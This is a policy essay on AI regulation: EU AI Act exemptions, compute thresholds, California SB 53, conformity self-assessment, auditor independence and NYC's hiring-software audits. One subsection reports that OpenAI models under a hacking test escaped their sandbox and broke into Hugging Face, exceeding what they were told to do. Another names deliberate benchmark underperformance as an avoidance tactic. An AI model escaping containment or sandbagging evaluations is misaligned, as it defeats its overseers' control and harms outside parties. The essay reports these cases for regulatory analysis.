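The evidence on companies' preparations does not yet show whether the postponement helped. The interviews in *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability* and Ros-Galvez's study of seven firms cover too few companies to show how many were ready in mid-2026. The Commission's consultations are also weak evidence, because companies that want a later deadline have a reason to stress how hard the current one is to meet. Firms that sell compliance software also have a reason to report that their potential customers are unprepared.

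An independent survey could do better by asking the same companies the same questions over time and asking about work that someone can verify. For example, it could ask how many of its high-risk systems a company had tested for bias in the past year, who tested them, and what the company changed as a result. These questions would be more useful than "Are you ready for the AI Act?", which mostly measures confidence. Ideally, the first round would have taken place before July 2026.

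Before December 2027, new policies, committees and certificates will be weak evidence that companies are using the time to prepare. So will adoption of EN 18286, unless product tests accompany it. Stronger evidence would be that compliance staff keep their jobs and their access to product teams through 2027, and that companies test systems the law doesn't yet oblige them to test, then delay or redesign some of them. Providers of biometric systems would also be booking outside assessors well before the deadline.

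If the duties are eroding, we would expect companies to be cutting or reassigning those staff and delaying tests until the last standard appears. An unusually large number of high-risk products might go on sale in October and November 2027, and their designs might then stay unchanged. Renewed lobbying for a later date would be ambiguous evidence if important standards were still missing, but hard to excuse if they had been published.

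Researchers can test this view sooner by looking at the duties that already apply. Since August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and since 2 December the marking duty has also covered older generative systems. Researchers can check compliance with both from outside, by using the chatbots and examining the images. If most companies comply, that would support the claim that they follow simple, clear rules. Widespread failure to comply would suggest that complexity and missing standards were not the main obstacle.

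## Does the law reach the systems and activities that matter?

The Omnibus kept the main high-risk requirements, but they protect people only from the systems they apply to. Suppose a law requires providers to test recruitment software for bias, and 100 such products are on sale. If 90 are exempt and the providers of the other ten test thoroughly, every provider obeys the law, but the 90 exempt products may never have been tested. An inspector who checked only the other ten for compliance would miss this.

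The 90 exempt companies never adopted the rule, so this is not policy–practice decoupling. But if one of their products wrongly rejects someone's application, the result for that person may be much the same as if the companies had adopted the rule and not followed it.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The AI Act treats a system built for one of its listed uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, as high-risk by default. Article 6(3) lets the provider decide that its system is an exception. To do so, the provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate with examples:

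- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a final report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A tool that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading could qualify.
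- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the relevant legal provisions for an official who will decide a benefits claim.

A system needs to meet only one of the conditions to qualify for the exemption, and the provider doesn't have to prove separately that it is harmless. The rationale is that such a system does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly because the exemption limits rules that protect fundamental rights. It also says that requiring a person to be involved is not enough on its own to escape high-risk status. The exemption does not apply to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product.

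A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever exemption condition it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping applicants by age is not necessarily profiling, but using their age and job history to predict who will resign within a year would be. The rule also covers profiling of people other than applicants. A tool that compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns might meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

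A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on sale. The document must describe the system's purpose, explain why it would otherwise be high-risk, name the condition that applies and explain why there is no profiling. National authorities can ask for the document at any time. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

The European Union kept both duties in the July 2026 Omnibus and called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it removed from the database entry the short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry will still name the condition the provider relies on, but a journalist or rejected applicant who looks up the product won't see why the provider thinks the system meets it. Only an authority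 can demand that explanation. If the authority disagrees, it can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and it can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them.

### A CV tool goes through the test

The Act covers a program that handles CVs for employers only if the program is an AI system, which means that it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count. A program that follows a manager's rule to reject everyone without a university degree could exclude more applicants than an AI model and still be outside the Act.

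If the program does use AI, it is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption, because the list of uses includes analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Whether it qualifies depends on what it does with the CVs.

| What the program does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies degrees, jobs and languages from CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | It organises information without judging applicants |
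| Gives each applicant a suitability score | High-risk | It evaluates applicants, probably by profiling them |
| Finds people who match a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk | It filters people |
| Lists search results in order of "relevance" | Probably high-risk, but open to argument | The order may work as a ranking |

The first three answers follow the European Commission's examples. Even if recruiters are free to ignore the suitability score, it is enough that the score appreciably influences the decision.

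The exempt database can work much like the high-risk shortlist, since a recruiter who searches it for "Python" and "five years' experience" also ends up with a shorter list of people. The Act's recitals mention searching as an example of preparatory work, while the Commission treats ranking as evaluation, and a modern search function usually searches and ranks. If it returns 400 CVs and the recruiter reads the first 20, the order greatly affects who is considered. The provider is the first to decide whether its product is exempt. The Commission's draft describes the exempt CV organiser as a narrow procedural task but cites the condition on preparatory tasks.

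The draft does close some obvious loopholes. A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting its product into an exempt database and a separate ranking module, because the European Commission would assess the two as one system if they work together to influence decisions. It also can't avoid them by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its advertising shows recruiters using the product. If a provider presents a general-purpose system such as a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. If the provider clearly excludes them and an employer uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, the employer may take on the provider's duties.

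Companies may not be able to rely firmly on the Commission's guidelines. The Commission has adopted its guidelines on what counts as an AI system, but it published the high-risk guidelines only as a draft, on 19 May 2026. They were originally due on 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Neither set of guidelines is binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

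### Counting operations

High-risk status depends on what a system is for, so even a tiny model can be high-risk if it scores job applicants. For general-purpose models, the AI Act and SB 53 instead treat the amount of computation used in training as a sign of danger. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

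A common way to estimate the figure is to multiply three numbers: the model's parameters (the adjustable values it learns), the tokens in its training data (words or parts of words), and six. The six is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct that parameter. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, this gives:

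6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations

That is almost five times the European threshold but less than half the Californian one. A model of the same size would need more than 83 trillion training tokens to exceed California's threshold. The estimate covers only the main training run, and both laws also count later training of the same model, so the legal total could be higher.

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) notes that critics have called the European threshold a haphazard proxy for risk, and that some smaller models are proving as powerful as larger ones. A model between the European and SB 53 thresholds could therefore be as capable as one that SB 53 covers.

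The European law is less exposed to this problem because its threshold is lower and is only a presumption. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can still count as posing systemic risk if evaluations show that its capabilities are comparable to those of the most advanced models. SB 53 makes the number of operations part of its definition of a frontier model, so a model below the threshold is not a frontier model under that law, however capable it is.

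However, SB 53 can cover a company without covering all of its models. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, at least one model above the compute threshold. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. One model above the threshold is therefore enough to oblige a company with that much revenue to publish a safety framework. But the framework has to cover only the company's frontier models, so the company can leave out a smaller model that performs just as well. A start-up with a model above the threshold but little revenue must report critical safety incidents but doesn't have to publish a framework.

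Saying that "SB 53 applies to Anthropic" or to another developer therefore leaves open which of its models the law covers. A company may well apply its framework to all its models, but doing so is voluntary for any model the law doesn't cover.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 both laws missed an incident of a kind that people worried about advanced AI had predicted for years. OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and put the models in an isolated test environment. The models escaped, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools.

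KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports OpenAI's explanation that the models concluded Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions over a matter of hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to OpenAI's evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. When OpenAI confirmed its role the following week, it was still unclear whether any customer or partner data had been taken.

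*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two models took part, while KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three. OpenAI named its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentioned a more capable model that it had not yet released.

OpenAI is exactly the sort of company that SB 53 is for, but the law did not require it to report the incident. Kumayama and colleagues list the four main kinds of critical safety incident:

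- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters), or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

The models had clearly escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and there was no sign of damage near the law's $1 billion catastrophic threshold. That rules out the first three. The fourth needs no injury, but KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. It is unclear whether that exclusion applies, because it covers evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. California could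 perhaps argue that the escape went beyond the test's purpose, but it would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

The public would have learned little from a report anyway, because public records laws don't apply to the reports that the Office of Emergency Services receives, and the Office publishes only an anonymised summary each year. The duty to have a safety framework is broader than the duty to report, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing a model and from a model that evades its developer's control. Under SB 53, OpenAI must therefore plan for an escape during testing, but it doesn't have to tell the state when one happens unless the consequences are terrible.

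The EU Act misses such incidents for a different reason: it generally exempts testing before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the breach therefore fell into a murky area for enforcement. The exemption fits the unreleased model well but Sol less so, because Sol appears to have been on the market already, and providers of released models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce those risks. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and an accidental attack on another company probably isn't one. Even if the Act applied to part of the incident, the AI Office had no enforcement powers until 2 August.

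Other laws may still apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same break-in would probably be a crime under US computer fraud law if a foreign state had carried it out. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. But no AI safety law required OpenAI to tell the public, so nobody knows how many similar incidents other developers have not disclosed.

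Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but that the work is not done. The law directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. An amendment could require a report whenever a model under test gains access to systems outside its developer's control, even if no one is hurt. According to Uuk, some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act. Those rules would help decide who pays for the damage after an escape, but they wouldn't by themselves ensure that the AI Office is told about the escape.

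### Avoidance, avoision and evasion

There is no sign that OpenAI organised its testing to stay outside either law, but other companies might do so. Yew and colleagues borrow the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but runs against its purpose and saves the company money. It lies between ordinary avoidance, which is lawful and may do no harm, and evasion, which breaks the law.

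If the company behind the CV tool removes the suitability score because compliance would cost more than the score earns, it has avoided the high-risk rules, and applicants no longer face the scoring those rules cover. If it replaces the score with a "relevance" order that has the same effect on who gets an interview, but can reasonably argue that this is only a search function, that is avoision. If it keeps the score but registers the product as a filing tool, it has evaded the law.

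Yew and colleagues sort the possible tactics by how much of the AI Act a company hopes to escape:

- Some tactics take a system out of the Act's scope altogether. A provider might place a person between an AI system outside Europe and the Europeans its output affects, and argue that only the person's decision reaches the EU.
- Others exploit an exemption. A company might label commercial development as scientific research, for example.
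- The rest move a system or model into a category with lighter duties. A developer could train a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that the small model performs nearly as well but stays below 10^25 operations.

Carmakers have done similar things. Chrysler designed a car so that US environmental rules would class it as a light truck. It imported the car as a passenger car to pay less tax, then removed the rear seats to regain the truck classification.

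Companies have a financial incentive to avoid the AI Act's requirements. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17 per cent. The evidence that companies are acting on this incentive is much weaker. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the Act, which was still new, and relied on examples from other fields. Some of the tactics they describe may also be illegal. One is training a model to do badly on benchmarks that would show its capabilities, which they compare to the devices Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. Those devices broke the law, and giving the AI Office rigged results probably would too.

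Cases are hardest to judge when the same conduct has an innocent explanation. For example, a developer might stay below 10^26 because better algorithms let it do more with less computing, which it would want to do even if SB 53 didn't exist. To show avoision, an investigator would need evidence from internal records, say, that a manager chose a smaller training run because of the threshold. But the motive hardly matters for safety, because a dangerous model that the law misses poses the same risk whether or not the developer meant to avoid the law.

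### In defence of narrow scope

The European Commission defends the short list of high-risk uses as a way to spare most AI systems in sensitive fields from unnecessary burdens. Its examples of exempt software make this quite persuasive. They include tools that schedule interviews, check a lawyer's membership number against the bar association's register, or email applicants to confirm receipt of their applications. If the makers of such tools had to set up risk management and pass a conformity assessment, they would spend a lot of money and protect almost nobody. Authorities would also have many more files to read and less time for the software that decides who gets an interview.

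Compute thresholds are also practical because a developer can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it starts. The developer can't know the model's capabilities until later, and experts may then disagree about the test results. The exemption for testing is also reasonable, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to find it, and a duty to report every failed test would reward those who tested less.

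Legislators do have to draw lines, but these arguments don't justify the particular lines in force. Sparing email tools from the burden doesn't require exempting a search function that effectively ranks people, and the need to test freely doesn't justify leaving a break-in at another company unreported. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related objection when he vetoed Wiener's earlier AI safety bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED. Coverage under the law he signed a year later also depends on the size of the training run.

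The European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year, and it can add uses, change the conditions in Article 6(3) and adjust the compute threshold without a new law. Changing who applies these criteria is harder. Providers decide first whether their own systems are exempt, much as employers in New York City have considerable discretion over whether that city's law on hiring software covers them.

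### The figures that are missing

Article 6 applies to the listed uses only from 2 December 2027, so there are no meaningful figures yet on how providers use the exemption. After that, the EU database should show how many systems providers have registered for each listed use as high-risk and as exempt, and under which condition they claimed each exemption. A large exempt share would not by itself show whether the exemptions were justified. If 80 per cent of registered recruitment tools were exempt, nearly all of those might be schedulers and email programs, or half of them might rank people.

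An authority could check whether tools are wrongly exempted under Article 6(3) by taking a random sample of exempt tools, requesting their written assessments and testing the products. For a CV tool, it could submit the same set of applications several times, changing one detail each time, and see whether the applicants a recruiter sees first also change. The share of wrongly exempted tools would be the most useful single measure of whether Article 6(3) works. Researchers could also compare how often exempt and high-risk tools lead employers to overlook qualified applicants.

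The database will miss providers that decide their product isn't intended for a listed use at all, because they don't need the exemption and so have nothing to document or register. Finding them would require starting from the products on sale, for instance by buying the 50 most popular recruitment programs and checking which are in the database. It would also help to record what these programs do before December 2027 and again a year later, to see whether providers had removed their scoring functions or only renamed the scores. Removal would mean the rules had changed the products even though few systems remained formally high-risk, while renaming would mean the exemption had become a loophole.

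For frontier models, regulators would need to know how much compute each developer used in training and how its models performed on tests, including models below the thresholds. If models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations regularly matched those above that threshold on dangerous capabilities, California would have good reason to lower it or add a capability test. Regulators would also need a confidential count of the times a model under test had reached systems outside its developer's control. One such incident in several years would support a narrow reporting duty, but one every few months would make a narrow duty very hard to justify.

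## Can companies be left to check their own compliance?

In most cases, a provider that accepts that its system is high-risk also decides whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The Act lists eight groups of high-risk uses. For seven of them, including recruitment, credit scoring and exam scoring, Article 43 has providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without outside assessors (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024).

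### How a provider approves its own product

This procedure, which the Act calls internal control, consists of three checks. A firm that sells recruitment software first verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, meets the Act's requirements. It then reviews its technical documentation to judge whether the software satisfies the rules, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation.

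If the firm is satisfied, it declares "on its sole responsibility" that the software complies, in the words of the annex reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*. It signs a declaration of conformity, registers the software in the EU database and adds the CE mark. It must keep the declaration for ten years in case an authority asks for it. If the firm later changes the software substantially, it must repeat the assessment, though VDE, a German testing organisation, notes an exception for changes the firm planned and documented in advance.

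An honest firm could learn a lot from this exercise, but each step relies on the firm's own documents and judgements. Suppose it tested the software mainly on applications from recent graduates and wrongly recorded that these were typical of the people its customers hire. The software might treat older applicants badly, and the firm could still complete all three checks without noticing, especially if the person who made the mistake also reviewed it.

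Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and products that other EU safety laws already cover. A biometric provider that has applied harmonised standards can choose between internal control and a notified body, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*. If it hasn't fully applied the standards, or none exist, it must use a notified body.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
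|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring and other listed uses that are not biometric | The provider |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system without standards to follow, or that follows them only in part | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be a notified body |

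A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can ask for more tests or run its own. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place, according to the text on activeMind.legal.

### What a provider gains by following a standard

Following a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to the authority. Suppose a future standard on bias required providers to compare how often their software recommends men and women, and the recruitment firm did so. An authority that suspected the software of unfairness would have to show that it falls short of the Act even though the firm followed the standard. Objecting that the firm should have used a stricter method wouldn't be enough. Without a standard,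 the firm would have to justify its choice of method.

Biometric providers gain more from following the standards, because doing so also frees them from compulsory outside assessment. The standards are late, and if they are still missing once the rules apply, a notified body will have to assess each new biometric system. When the standards arrive, many providers will be able to assess themselves.

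Companies help write these standards, and a large software company can send an engineer to years of committee meetings far more easily than a group representing job applicants can. Some of the committee's decisions are only partly technical, such as how large a difference between men and women is acceptable. Anyone convinced by Edelman's account of deferential American judges therefore has reason to worry about a law that makes deference the starting point.

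This deference has limits. The European Commission must accept a standard before it has legal effect, and an authority can overturn the presumption with evidence. Under Article 82 of the Act, an authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the rules but endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. European authorities could become as deferential as those judges if they only read files, but a product test would give them the evidence to disagree with the provider.

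### The defence from product safety law

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set broad safety requirements, left the technical details to standards bodies, and let the makers of most ordinary products declare their own products compliant. Companies sell toys, machinery and electrical goods across Europe on this basis, though outside organisations called notified bodies check some of the more dangerous products.

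There are good arguments for letting companies check their own compliance. The manufacturer knows the product best and can test it while engineers can still change the design. A public authority that had to approve every product would need a very large staff and would delay updates to software that might change every month. The signed declaration also names a company that authorities can hold responsible if the declaration is false.

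AI also has few outside assessors with relevant experience. The Act's recitals describe the limited role of notified bodies as suitable for at least an initial phase. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other listed uses without a new law.

Experience with self-assessment of ordinary products such as kettles may not carry over to recruitment software. Engineers know how a kettle can hurt someone, and two laboratories that test the same kettle should get the same result. A customer who gets an electric shock knows about it, but a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the software was unfair. Experience with ordinary products therefore supports self-assessment mainly where failures are easy to see or measure.

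Sending every product to an outside assessor might not solve the problem, because the assessor may depend on the company it assesses. In most auditing markets, companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant in three seasons, measure its emissions and report to the state pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when plants no longer chose and paid these auditors.

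The old system had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

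The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. The researchers left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the other half they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
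- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew these "back-checks" could happen but not when.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at some plants under the old system to find out how accurate ordinary audits were. Those auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Their readings for soot and other particles in the air were especially inaccurate. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the particle limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent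 of the back-checks.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, which let Duflo and colleagues compare each firm's reports under the two. These firms were more truthful when the plant didn't choose or pay them, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued, and too many readings still fell just below the limit.

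The plants with the new audits also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions themselves and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants improved most. They also risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far above the limit.

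Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depended on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still gain customers by being lenient. Their other data suggest that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

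### What Gujarat implies for AI audits

European providers that need a notified body can choose any of them, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. The annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a provider to declare that it has not applied to another notified body. That should stop providers from applying to several and keeping the best result, but a provider can still apply first to the body with the most lenient reputation. Notified bodies must meet independence requirements and can lose their status, but Gujarat had similar safeguards.

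An authority could copy the experiment quite closely by assigning assessors at random, paying them from a levy on providers, having a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests, and paying accurate assessors more. But random assignment needs enough qualified assessors, and there may be few in the first years.

Back-checks also need something that two people can measure the same way. A second engineer can retest a chimney ten days later, and a second auditor can recalculate how often a recruitment program recommends men and women. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a human overseer understands the program well enough. And if an official test measures the wrong thing, back-checks will only confirm that auditors ran it honestly.

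In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants, so owners knew that a bad report could have serious consequences. Honest AI audits would change developer practice less if the authority receiving them never acted on them. Also, between 26 and 36 per cent of the plants in each group submitted no audit in any given year, often because they claimed the rules did not apply to them. Better incentives for auditors did not solve this problem, which has been much larger in New York City.

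### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and its law, Local Law 144, has the longest record of any AI rule of this kind. The city council passed it in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which writes the detailed rules and enforces the law, postponed the start twice and began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

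The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores or ranks applicants. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The notice must also explain how to request another selection process, though the employer usually doesn't have to grant the request. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

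The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If 200 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 35 of the women, the selection rates are 50 and 35 per cent. The "impact ratio" for women is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.70. American employers usually aim for at least 0.8, because under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination cases a lower ratio is a sign that a selection method may be unfair. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool, though it risks a lawsuit under other laws.

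The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" the employer's own judgement. The department's rules interpret this narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from people or other evidence. An employer is therefore covered if it gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight and two interviews 30 per cent each, but not if it gives the score 30 per cent and the interviews 35 per cent each, unless it lets the score overrule the rest. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that if the hiring manager in fact pays most attention to the score, it is unclear how anyone would find out.

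*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Software vendors asked for narrower definitions, exceptions and more control over the audits, and one recruitment platform wanted to use an internal team instead of an independent auditor. Civil society groups wanted to remove the phrase "substantially assist" because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the phrase, and it stayed. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they weren't neutral observers, but employers largely went on to do what the civil society groups had expected.

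### Why a missing audit proves little

Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports looked for signs of compliance a few months after enforcement began. Their paper, *Null Compliance* (2024), reports that 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and only 13 had posted a notice to applicants, with 11 posting both.

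The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use such software, might not have heard of the law, might have decided that the law didn't cover its software, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it chose not to publish, have notified applicants by email or post, or have put the documents where the students didn't find them. Only some of these would be violations, and outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to a given employer. Because of this problem, which the researchers call "null compliance", they could count the employers that complied but couldn't estimate how many did not.

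The students also wrote to employers to check their findings. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits the students had missed. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. It is not known whether that change made its hiring fairer.

The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing business told researchers on a related project that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search, without saying why.

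Employers may have had a financial reason to hide bad results. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation would be $547,500 a year, and the city might never impose it, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. Employers with good results had little to lose by publishing. The audits that job seekers could find may therefore have been the least useful for exposing discrimination, although *Null Compliance* does not claim to prove this.

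The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Many more audits may have appeared since 2023, but a later search would have the same problem, because employers still decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

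### How auditors describe the work

Groves and colleagues also interviewed 17 people who worked with the law, most of them auditors or related advisers, between July 2023 and January 2024. Most thought the law had good aims but didn't work well. Several said clients first asked whether an audit was worth paying for.

The interviewees disagreed about what counted as an independent auditor. For some early audits, employers used another of their own departments, on the theory that this was independent enough. Some audit firms also sold advice on how to fix problems, while others thought an auditor should never do both. The city had no system for accrediting auditors, so no one could settle the question.

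Auditors often struggled to get data. The law puts the duties on the employer, but the vendor that built the software may hold the information the auditor needs, and vendors were reluctant to share it. Employers often did not know applicants' ethnicity or sex. The rules forbid guessing, but several interviewees said some auditors guessed anyway, for instance from people's names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

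Auditors also had a lot of freedom to choose which data to use. One told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit may leave out certain periods if it discloses this. In the example above, suppose that 20 of the 100 women applied in March and the software selected only two of them. Without March, it would have selected 33 of 80 women, or 41 per cent. If the rate for men stayed at 50 per cent, the women's ratio would rise from 0.70 to about 0.83, just above the usual threshold.

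The interviews also contain the best evidence that the law did some good. One auditor said the law had made clients think about responsible AI and write down what their systems did, which helped ordinary employees feel entitled to an opinion on how the company used AI. Others had used the audit to interest clients in broader work on data and ethics. Auditors sell these services, so they have a reason to describe them as valuable. Nobody has checked whether the clients' hiring became fairer.

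The law also created a market for cheaper compliance. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their auditing company built to automate the tests the law requires. They found problems with the range of groups the law covers and the reliability of the data. Automation could free auditors to investigate such problems, but it could equally help employers produce a routine report each year without investigating further.

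### The same 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The city department had examined 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

These were potential violations that the city had not fully investigated. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. The 32 names came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The problems therefore appeared among employers that had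 made a visible effort to comply, and the count excludes the thousands that had not published an audit.

The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and an agreement with the city's technology office for expert help. According to DLA Piper, the department used neither when it judged the 32 companies. It relied mostly on complaints, but when state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

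Rejected applicants can't see how an employer weighed a score, so few would have known they had something to complain about. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. *Null Compliance* had suggested that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state auditors concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

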